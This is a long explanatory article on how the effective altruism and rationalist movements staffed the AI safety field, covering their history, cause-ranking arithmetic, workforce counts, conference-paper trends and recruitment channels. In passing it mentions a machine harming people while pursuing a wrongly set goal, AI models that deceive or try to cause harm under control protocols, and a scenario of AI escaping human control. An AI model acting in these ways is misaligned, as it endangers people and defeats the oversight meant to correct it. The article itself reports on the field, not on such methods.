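# How effective altruism and the rationalist community recruited and shaped the AI safety workforce

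## The two movements and the field they helped to staff

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, then donate or choose careers accordingly. The rationalist community is a looser group, gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong, whose members want to reason better and have worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from the start. AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and for years it was a tiny field with little presence in universities. The two movements overlap, and much of the field's early workforce came through one or the other.

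### Effective altruism

Effective altruism began with charitable giving. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell to evaluate charities full time, after they and colleagues in finance had looked for the best places to donate and found little good data. In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated how much good his own income could do. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he found that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that a professor who kept living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a lifetime. Ord's reasoning drew on Peter Singer's 1972 argument that most people would ruin a good suit to save a drowning child, so they should also give up luxuries to save people who are dying of poverty far away.

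Ord, his fellow philosopher William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined within a year and together pledged $21 million, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. Membership has since passed 10,000.

The effective altruism movement got its name after it had begun, and partly by accident. In December 2011 seventeen people voted on a name for a new umbrella charity for Giving What We Can and a sister project on careers, and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". They had not meant the charity to be public-facing. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) sets out and defends the Centre's own definition, which has two parts: using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer.

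MacAskill excluded any duty to give from this definition so that people with many different moral views could join in. Many members feel such a duty anyway. In an open survey of 1,843 of them in 2017, 56.5 per cent saw effective altruism more as an obligation and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity. The definition also specifies no cause, only that people should count everyone's wellbeing equally and look for whatever does the most good, so a member could move from malaria to AI and still accept all of it.

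### The rationalist community

The rationalist movement began with AI. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human machines. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such machines might not share human values. The institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, dates its turn towards that problem to the same period.

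Yudkowsky then ran short of people to work with. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes him as frustrated by his failed attempts to teach other subscribers to a mailing list Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. He withdrew to do research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills that AI safety research needed until a community existed that could find and train researchers without him. He and the economist Robin Hanson began writing Overcoming Bias in November 2006. In February 2009, his posts there became the starting material for LessWrong.

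MIRI lists those posts among his "field-building efforts". Field-building means increasing the number and skill of the people in a field, rather than doing its research. On this account, the hope of recruiting researchers is older than LessWrong. Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, understood that MIRI's early budget also went mainly to such work for several years, including public writing, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit, before MIRI made technical research its main business in 2013.

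### Where they overlap and where they differ

In the 2025 essay *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, an effective altruist recalls that LessWrong was one of the best places to discuss effective altruism's ideas before the movement had a name. The essay reports that a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey identified as effective altruists, and that 7 per cent of respondents to that year's EA survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than through GiveWell and Giving What We Can combined. These numbers are rough because both surveys reached only people who chose to fill them in, but they fit the writer's impression that the groups overlap, though most people in either one do not identify with the other. The two communities mix a good deal in the San Francisco Bay Area but hardly meet in some other cities.

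Effective altruists and rationalists differ mostly in emphasis. A commenter on *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* wrote that effective altruists start from doing good and value truth-seeking because it helps, while rationalists start from truth-seeking and come to doing good second. Rationalists accuse effective altruists of caring too much about looking respectable, and effective altruists accuse rationalists of navel-gazing and tolerating repulsive ideas.

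Some critics treat the two movements as one. Rao's *EA Safety* (2026) describes a single "EA formation" that includes philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry, and argues that shared ideas and methods matter more than who counts as a member. This description fits the AI side of both movements tolerably well, but not someone who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities and has never read LessWrong. Membership is also hard to establish, because neither movement has a formal roll and some people refuse the label. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as being considered a key figure in effective altruism's early days, though he now denies any link to it.

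### What AI safety covers

AI safety includes both technical research and policy work. The best-known technical part is alignment, which Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as the attempt to make AI act in line with human values. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.) The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the worry with a thought experiment about a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine has no reason to spare anything it could turn into paperclips, including people. It could cause this harm without malice, because its designers gave it the wrong goal.

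AI governance is the part of AI safety concerned with laws, institutions, standards and policy. An engineer who tests whether a model deceives its users and a lawyer who drafts a rule on reporting accidents both work in AI safety, but only the lawyer works in governance. Many people in both kinds of work want above all to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

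### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruists needed some way to compare problems as unlike as malaria and rogue machines. Karnofsky developed one around 2013, at the GiveWell project that grew into Open Philanthropy. It asks how much good would come of solving a problem (importance), how few resources already go to it (neglectedness) and how far extra resources would get (tractability). The EA Forum credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with turning these questions into quantities in late 2014. Multiplied together, they give the thing a donor or job-seeker wants to know:

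good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Effective altruists compare problems by multiplying three factors. Importance is the good done per percent of a problem solved, tractability is the percent solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. An extra year of someone's work can replace the extra dollar in the formula.

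80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity whose largest donor is Coefficient Giving, turns the formula into a scorecard in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The scores are logarithmic because the quantities vary so widely. A quantity ten times as large scores two points higher, and adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The example below scores two problems using invented inputs.

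| | A disease | A risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: solving it would... | save 100 million years of healthy life a year (12) | cut the risk of extinction by 1% (14) |
| Neglectedness: current spending | $1 billion a year (4) | $10 million a year (8) |
| Tractability: doubling the effort would solve... | 10% of it (6) | 1% of it (4) |
| Total | 22 | 26 |

The extinction risk is ten times harder to make progress on but still scores four points higher, mostly because it is more neglected. A four-point lead means that an extra person or dollar does a hundred times as much good there.

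A simpler version of this reasoning had earlier favored malaria nets. Because health in poor countries gets far less money than health in rich ones, a donor can save a life there for about $5,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?*. Many studies also show that nets prevent malaria. Anyone who accepts that a child's distance does not matter will find it hard to do more good by giving close to home.

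The next step was to argue that distance in time does not matter either. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that the future could hold an astronomical number of happy lives, and Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis argued at length for shaping the far future. For someone who accepts this, extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves because it also prevents future lives, so anything that might cause it scores much higher on importance. It tends to score higher on neglectedness too. 80,000 Hours reasons that society badly undervalues future generations, so people who do value them should find good opportunities that others have not taken.

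No trial can show that a piece of alignment research prevents a catastrophe, so the scorecard uses expected value. A 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem scores the same as the certainty of solving a tenth of it, which allowed speculative research to compete with malaria nets.

The last step in the argument gave those who accepted it a reason to change career rather than donate. Early effective altruists had often favoured "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate more. From around 2015 the movement's central organisations played this down, partly because billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had committed large sums. Money seemed plentiful and skilled people scarce, as in AI safety, which had a small funding gap and needed deep technical expertise.

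The ranking in the table is fragile. It would become a tie if avoiding extinction were worth a hundred times less than the scorecard assumes, or if doubling the effort would solve a ten-thousandth of the problem instead of a hundredth. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs between its yardsticks "extremely uncertain" and says that tractability is typically the hardest factor to score. Rao objects more fundamentally that the movement is good at quantifying its doubts inside a model but poor at doubting the model, including its assumptions about what has value and what counts as evidence. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has moved further towards big and difficult problems. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that over the past decade the organisation has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability.

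Longtermism is also less essential to the conclusion than its prominence suggests. More than eight billion people are alive now, so lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save over 80 million lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks the danger is both large and near can therefore favor AI safety over bed nets without being a longtermist, but they must also believe that the work has a real chance of lowering the risk.

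Some effective altruists moved from global health to AI, while others were already concerned with AI when the movement got its name. The first EA survey, in 2014, let respondents pick several causes, and 71 per cent of them supported work on global poverty, while 54 per cent already supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. By 2019, 22 per cent said they had switched to the long-term future or existential risk since joining.

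### A field short of people

A new science usually recruits through universities, where professors train students who later become professors. Alignment had very little of this, because until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Exceptions included Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. But federal agencies showed little interest in funding alignment research, and students who cared about prestige had good reason to choose another field.

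Academic disdain kept other people out of AI safety, but it was less of a deterrent to many people in the two movements. They had read the arguments, often years earlier on LessWrong, and many had the mathematics or programming that the work required. 80,000 Hours warns its readers that following its advice "might mean looking a little weird". They were also used to favouring neglected problems, so the disdain made the subject more attractive to them.

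Whether that was wise depends on why the academics stayed away. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign only when other people are neglecting a problem for bad reasons, and a professor who thought the subject speculative would have said the reasons were good. Academic interest, at least, has since shifted towards the movements' view. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students, so the field no longer has to rely on two small communities for recruits.

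### Chronology

Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up the Singularity Institute in 2000. Overcoming Bias followed in November 2006, GiveWell in 2007, LessWrong in February 2009 and Giving What We Can that November. 80,000 Hours started in 2011, the year effective altruism got its name and GiveWell began working with Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. That partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, drew many effective altruists towards AI safety. OpenAI opened in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism. MIRI shifted much of its effort from research to public warnings in 2023. Bostrom's Future of Humanity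 Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024, and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In September 2026 senior US officials attacked effective altruism by name, as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which Shultz (2026) lamented in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*.

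## How large the workforce is, and how much of it comes from these movements

AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Both figures come from Stephen McAleese, who published the later one in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the other 500 worked in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. These totals are rough, but the evidence on how many of these people belong to effective altruism or the rationalist community is much weaker.

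### Counting the staff

McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then judged the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications, a step he calls "an intuitive guess". He found 67 active technical organisations. The largest were the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 full-time equivalents), Anthropic (40) and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do (31). The largest non-technical organisations were the European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40).

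He had made a similar list three years earlier for *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. Comparing the two lists shows fast growth, especially outside technical research.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The last column takes the ratio of the two counts and spreads it over three years. For the whole field:

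(1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.40, or 40 per cent a year

McAleese's own growth rates are much lower, at 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest. He fitted them to estimates for every year from 2010 to 2025, so they average a slow decade with a few fast years. He also assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it is now. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety staff in every year from its founding in 2010 to 2025. This assumption leaves out growth within organisations and makes the early headcounts too high. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this work in 2015, where the model had about 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing, and had got 28 per cent a year for technical researchers.

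The 40 per cent figure, by contrast, overstates growth, because some of the organisations McAleese added the second time already existed in 2022 and had been missed. In his published tables, the organisations that were open in 2022 add up to about 680 FTEs at their 2025 sizes, compared with his 2022 estimate of 400. Growth from 680 to 1,100 would be 17 per cent a year, but this counts only new organisations and assumes the older ones did not grow. The true rate probably lies between 17 and 40 per cent. The rise from 100 to 500 in non-technical staff is the least reliable part of the increase, because nearly 300 of the 500 work at organisations that were already open in 2022.

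The number of researchers who tag their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance" is a sign of growth in governance that does not depend on the list of employers. McAleese found 45 in 2022, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Tags are easy to add, so some of these people may have relabelled work they were already doing.

The totals are probably too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who work on the subject without using the label. The researcher also estimated the centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 on McAleese's list, and thought that the list was missing many Chinese groups.

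The figures for the big companies also look small. The technical list gives Google DeepMind 30 people, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and OpenAI's Superalignment team alone once had about 20. McAleese replied that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and had included only teams that work on safety full-time. He conceded that this could miss many staff who work on it some of the time.

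Other errors made the count too high. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant, since it also covers AI ethics and the humanities. McAleese had also listed Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader noticed, he removed the duplicate and listed 30 staff.

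Another reader pointed out that each recount had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true technical total might be 1.5 times the current one, or even double it, which would mean 900 to 1,200 staff. The inference is weak, because the change in how McAleese treats an organisation's early years would have raised the old figures anyway. Still, most of the known errors are omissions, so a total between one and two thousand seems more likely than one below 1,100. Earlier estimates were even less precise. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90 per cent range from 100 to 1,500.

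These figures don't show who belongs to either movement. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation account for 135 of the 1,100, and a civil servant there may have come from effective altruism or have no connection to it.

### Growth from outside

Research papers show whether the field is spreading beyond the organisations on such lists. In July 2026, researchers with a grant from the AI safety training organisation BlueDot published a classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). They used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, a neighbouring subject such as fairness or reliability, or AI capabilities in general. It classified 2,328 papers as safety.

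| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew far faster than McAleese's headcount. It rose more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025 alone, which hiring at the organisations on his list could not plausibly explain.

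The researchers then looked for links to organisations that specialise in safety. They listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, searched for those names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgments, and had a language model check every match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the researchers could retrieve had one. Papers without a link rose from 4 to 804 and made up about 85 per cent of the increase.

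The 2019 share is unreliable because it is based on only nine papers, and it would have moved by 11 points if the model had classified one of them differently. Pooling all the years before 2026 gives a more reliable comparison. Roughly 450 of some 1,330 safety papers from those years had a link, or about a third, against 16 per cent in 2026, so the fall does not depend on the small 2019 sample. The researchers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but including those would raise the 2026 figure only to 17 or 18 per cent. The list of organisations is a bigger concern, because people chose what went on it, and papers from any organisation they left out count as outside work.

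The link is also a poor measure of involvement in either movement. The list includes Google DeepMind, which appears on 107 of the safety papers, and OpenAI, which appears on 74. An engineer at either company counts as an insider whether or not they have any connection to effective altruism, while a doctoral student who has read LessWrong since school but lives on a university stipend counts as an outsider.

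Funding is a slightly closer measure. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, against 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute, the next two philanthropic funders. Those 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of all the safety papers. Some authors will have taken Open Philanthropy's money without saying so where the search could find it, but the remaining papers are too numerous for this to explain many of them.

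Conference papers are also an unrepresentative sample of the field's work. Much AI safety research is published as blog posts, reports and preprints, which the classification leaves out and which people close to the two movements have long favoured. The conference papers tend to be on subjects that were already established in machine learning. There are 657 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 298 on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. Only nine are on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

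An author from outside may also have different reasons for doing the work. A company that sells a chatbot wants it to resist abuse whether or not anyone there worries about human extinction. In another survey, only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. So the papers are good evidence that safety research has spread well beyond the organisations that once did most of it, but weak evidence that the movements' main concern has spread with it.

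### How many belong to the movements

People can count as coming from a movement because they first heard of AI safety through it, call themselves members, share its values or are paid with its money, and many people fit only one of these definitions. Researchers can estimate the size of the workforce from a list of employers and guesses about how many people each one employs. To estimate how many of those people come from these movements, they must also choose one definition and survey a representative sample of the field.

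McAleese's 2022 post cites an estimate that effective altruism had about 2,000 "highly engaged" members in 2021, of whom 450 were working on AI safety. That is more than the 400 people he counted in the entire field a year later. Either his count missed a lot of people, or the 450 included some he would have left out, such as part-timers. Committed effective altruists were evidently a big part of the field at that point, but these two figures can't be used to calculate their share.

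A more relevant survey came from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme. In spring 2024 the company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares the two groups' personalities, values and opinions but doesn't report how many of the researchers identified with either movement. That figure would have been hard to produce because AE Studio meant the second survey for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, and so was trying to separate the two groups rather than measure their overlap. When a reader asked about people who belonged to both, the company replied that some overlap was unavoidable and that its main results held up when it filtered the data in different ways.

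Even a direct question about identity would have given a biased answer. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, say they recruited virtually all the researchers by posting on LessWrong. An alignment researcher who never visits a rationalist forum had little chance of seeing the survey.

The reward for taking part may have skewed the sample further. AE Studio gave $40 for each eligible respondent to a charity the respondent chose, and 37 of the 93 donations went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money. One respondent had seen the survey promoted in the camp's chat group, filled it in to get the camp the donation, and doubted whether they counted as an alignment researcher. Another reader, who had given up on the survey halfway through, expected the respondents to be junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about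 80 per cent of them had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. This is a fair answer to the concern that respondents were amateurs, but it doesn't address their recruitment through LessWrong.

The survey provides slight evidence that many alignment researchers see themselves as different from the typical effective altruist or rationalist. In their written answers, they mentioned backgrounds in science and engineering and hands-on work on technical problems. But the question invited this contrast by asking what set the typical alignment researcher apart from "the typical EA/rationalist type", and a language model summarised the replies. On a questionnaire about moral values, the effective altruists put more weight on compassion and the researchers put more on liberty. These differences do not show how far the two groups overlap, since groups can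 differ on average and still share many members.

Without a proper survey, the only estimates are guesses by people who know the field. Several appear in the comments on *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025), an essay by the director of 80,000 Hours' web programme. One commenter, Ben West, thought that effective altruists usually made up less than a quarter of the "trust and safety" teams at frontier AI companies, which deal with misuse of their products. He put the share above 80 per cent on the scrappiest and least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. If both guesses are right, as they could be, any single percentage for the field depends mostly on how many people doing each kind of work it includes.

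Caleb Parikh went further in the same discussion, claiming that the vast majority of people doing the best work in AI safety were more or less effective altruists. He named thirteen influential people, including Yudkowsky, as at least close to the movement. He was judging by values such as altruism and a willingness to take strange ideas seriously, and he accepted that some of them would not call themselves effective altruists. He also admitted some selection bias, because he knows many effective altruists.

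Another commenter found the claim somewhat circular. If the best work means the work that the movement recommends, at small institutes that it steers people towards, it is unsurprising that the movement's people do it. A third objected that the people who really shape AI are the ones building it, and denied that almost everyone at the top AI companies holds such values. That changes the question from who works on safety to who has power over AI, but it is a reminder that a movement can supply much of a field's workforce without controlling the technology those workers worry about.

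A much lower guess than Parikh's came in early 2026 from a critic of a survey of 59 people at a summit on existential risk. The summit's organisers described those surveyed as leaders and key thinkers in the field. The critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests who shared the outlook of effective altruism and a few closely connected offices, and guessed that this group accounted for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic listed circles that the survey might have under-represented, including those around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning. By that reckoning MIRI is outside the group, although Parikh would have counted its co-founder, Yudkowsky, as part of it.

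A survey asking people whether they identify as effective altruists would tend to understate the movement's influence, because it would only record whether they accept the label. An established researcher has little to gain from accepting it, and someone who dislikes one part of effective altruism may refuse it while agreeing with most of the rest. A list like Parikh's, which counts people by their values, overstates the movement's membership.

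Whatever share of the workforce came from these movements in 2021, it has probably fallen since. Governments and universities now employ many people in the field, and most of the growth in papers has come from authors with no visible link to the field's specialist organisations. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill writes that AI safety has "its own momentum and independent set of institutions". Koehler published comments from anonymous colleagues with her essay. One agreed that people no longer need effective altruism to take up the work. Another said that many of those most excited about working on AI safety had come through effective altruism, and that this remained true after other routes opened.

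## How people are first reached and persuaded

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had put them on their current career path. They included staff at AI companies and at research and policy organisations, as well as promising newcomers. Each person named four influences without a list of options to choose from. A grantmaker on the team that ran the survey published the most common answers in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), and the table gives a selection of them.

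| Influence | People who listed it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| ESPR, a rationality camp for teenagers | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship, for secondary-school students | 6 | 2% |

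The team had a stake in these answers because it funds university groups, 80,000 Hours and the charity that runs the conferences. Sixty per cent of respondents listed something it was funding. The team also chose whom to ask, and it asked people who had stayed, so the results don't show how many students a university group put off for each one it recruited.

### Essays, fan fiction and blogs

Yudkowsky's writing tends to reach bookish people who like long arguments, some of them still at school. His fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, appeals to a wider audience than his blog posts. He published it online in instalments from 2010 to 2015 under the pen name Less Wrong. In this version, Harry was raised by a scientist and investigates magic by experiment. Little of the story is about AI, but readers who look up the pen name find a forum full of people who worry about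 AI.

Nobody then asks the reader to do anything in particular. Readers can read more, comment or go to a local meetup, but they can easily drift away, especially if the forum's jargon puts them off. Ryan Kidd, for example, read the fan fiction and LessWrong at secondary school but did not expect human-level AI soon. He did not return to the idea until around 2020, when he encountered it through effective altruism while doing a physics doctorate and helping to run the student group at the University of Queensland. By then he had moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, turned him towards AI. Two research institutes rejected him before he joined the pilot of MATS, a research training programme that he now helps to lead.

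According to *EA Survey 2022*, a falling share of people first hear of effective altruism through LessWrong, and the same is true of Alexander's blog. The survey probably understates LessWrong's role in AI safety, though, because someone who read Yudkowsky's essays there could have named either him or the site as the source.

Rationalist writing and organisations also put some people off. Open Philanthropy ran an earlier survey in 2020, with up to 217 respondents, and published its findings on the EA Forum. Respondents disliked things associated with the rationalist community more often than other things, and more often thought these had affected them badly. Yet Yudkowsky's works were among the strongest positive influences, and LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops for adults, were close behind.

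### Camps and workshops

The camps look for gifted teenagers, usually strong at mathematics, and bring them together for a week or two of classes on reasoning and related subjects. ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship got only thirteen mentions between them in the 2023 survey, but because camps are small, that could still be a high rate per participant. Most of the teenagers are years away from a job, and those who stay interested usually join a university group or attend another workshop next.

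Workshops for students and graduates can lead to work much faster. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes the career of Max, who had believed since secondary school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime but did not know that anyone was trying to make it safe. In 2022 he went to a small retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another guest offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine-learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in the area but stayed for six weeks. Redwood took him on as an intern, and by the time he graduated, someone he got to know there had offered him a job.

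The grantmaker speculates that people who have thought about AI risk only in the abstract begin to see a career change as a real possibility when they meet others at the same stage. Max's story fits this explanation, but the retreat may simply have introduced a capable student to people who were hiring. Either way, people who aren't invited miss the benefit.

### University groups

Student groups often reach people in their first weeks at university. In 2015, someone handed Marius Hobbhahn Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during his first week at university. A Harvard student named Gabe got *The Precipice* as a freshman and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk.

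Groups usually ask newcomers to take an introductory course next. Participants do weekly readings and discuss them in small groups, often led by an older student. Effective altruism groups' courses cover several causes, while AI safety groups' courses start with alignment or governance. Organisers then point the keenest participants to a retreat, a conference or a fellowship, which is a fixed-term, usually paid programme of training or placement.

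Another Harvard student, Adam, had thought since he was young that a superintelligent machine would be frightening, but had not expected one in his lifetime. He joined the AI safety group's reading course, found the people "extremely cool" and made most of his close friends there. Progress in language models persuaded him that the problem was urgent. He met Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, at one of the group's retreats, and went on to MATS and then took a job at Redwood. It is hard to say whether the readings or the friendships influenced him more.

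Many students stop after the course, or apply for a fellowship, get rejected and give up. The groups are fragile because their organisers graduate. At Harvard, Gabe became director of the AI safety group after others had left.

The benefits of local groups are concentrated at a few universities. Open Philanthropy asked respondents to its 2020 survey what had most increased the good they expected to do. By their own estimates, university groups accounted for 65 to 75 per cent of the benefit from all local groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard for 40 to 55 per cent. Princeton and MIT contributed much less. Some groups were older than others, and Open Philanthropy had mostly invited people it or its advisers knew, which would favour universities where it already had contacts.

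Recruiting students also takes time to produce results. Hobbhahn took two bachelor's courses, a master's and part of a doctorate before he did MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who expected AI to surpass top experts by 2028, said they would already be giving less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that newcomers can be useful without five years of research experience, since AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge, and that most of what people in the field achieve does not come from research.

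### Conferences and friends

Conferences mostly reach people who are already interested. The main ones are EA Global and the smaller, locally organised EAGx events, where participants spend much of their time in prearranged one-to-one meetings. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) describes going to EAGxOxford that September to ask how to get into the field. One person advised, "Do things. Ideally with other people", reasoning that newcomers need to form views and revise them quickly. Madeleine L left convinced that such meetings were valuable.

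In *EA Survey 2022*, respondents most often first heard about effective altruism through a personal contact, such as a friend (22.6 per cent), followed by 80,000 Hours (13.5 per cent) and books, articles and blog posts (13.1 per cent). Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to have first heard through a personal contact (30.2 per cent against 18.4 per cent).

Conversations matter later on too. When Open Philanthropy asked respondents in 2020 about the few largest influences on them, organisations got about 40 per cent of the credit, particular people 30 per cent, written works 15 per cent and groups and forums 10 per cent. By this measure, a few individuals had as much influence as whole organisations. A friend usually asks for something small, such as applying to one programme. Catherine, who now works on AI governance, argued about AI safety with friends from the Oxford group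 and applied for a summer fellowship because someone in the group said to.

### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a career. It tries to take people from first hearing about a problem to a job working on it, and had 50 staff by early 2026.

The career guide is its broadest introduction. It covers choosing a problem, finding work that suits you and making a plan, and it long served readers who had no particular interest in AI. The second edition, published in 2023 after FTX collapsed, put more weight on avoiding harm and used Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale about earning to give. The charity added two chapters on AI for the next edition, due in bookshops in May 2026.

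The podcast consists mostly of long interviews with experts, and people spent about 375,000 hours listening to or watching it in 2024. Video reaches far more people. In July 2025 the charity launched a YouTube channel with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly advances beyond human control. The film had 5.1 million views by September.

Few of the people who see such material change careers. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports spending $4.8 million in two and a half years on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships. Its newsletter list doubled to more than 560,000 subscribers between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. But its analysis then suggested that the ads were too expensive a way to attract promising people, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

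Readers who want personal help can then apply for a free call with an adviser, who discusses their plans and may introduce them to people in the field. Far more people now want a call than the advisers can speak to.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 25 | 14 |

People who got a call in 2024 rated it 6 out of 7 for usefulness on average, but the rating is weak evidence of whether they changed jobs.

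Anyone can use the 80,000 Hours job board, which carried about 5,500 vacancies and got 960,000 clicks in 2024. The charity knew of 142 people who had found a position through it that year, and thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times what it has tracked. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that staff surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 further placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come through the board, though the number of weak applicants from it had also grown.

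80,000 Hours, the best-known recruiter in the field, also headhunts by sending employers lists of candidates. From 2023 to mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which its list had made some difference. In a 2026 job advertisement, it said that about half the people hired for the jobs it searched for had never been in its database.

### The argument for an AI safety career

The charity 80,000 Hours starts its argument from its ranking of the world's problems, which puts AI at the top. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* adds that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff, so AI safety needs more people of every kind. Each reader's best choice depends on three further considerations.

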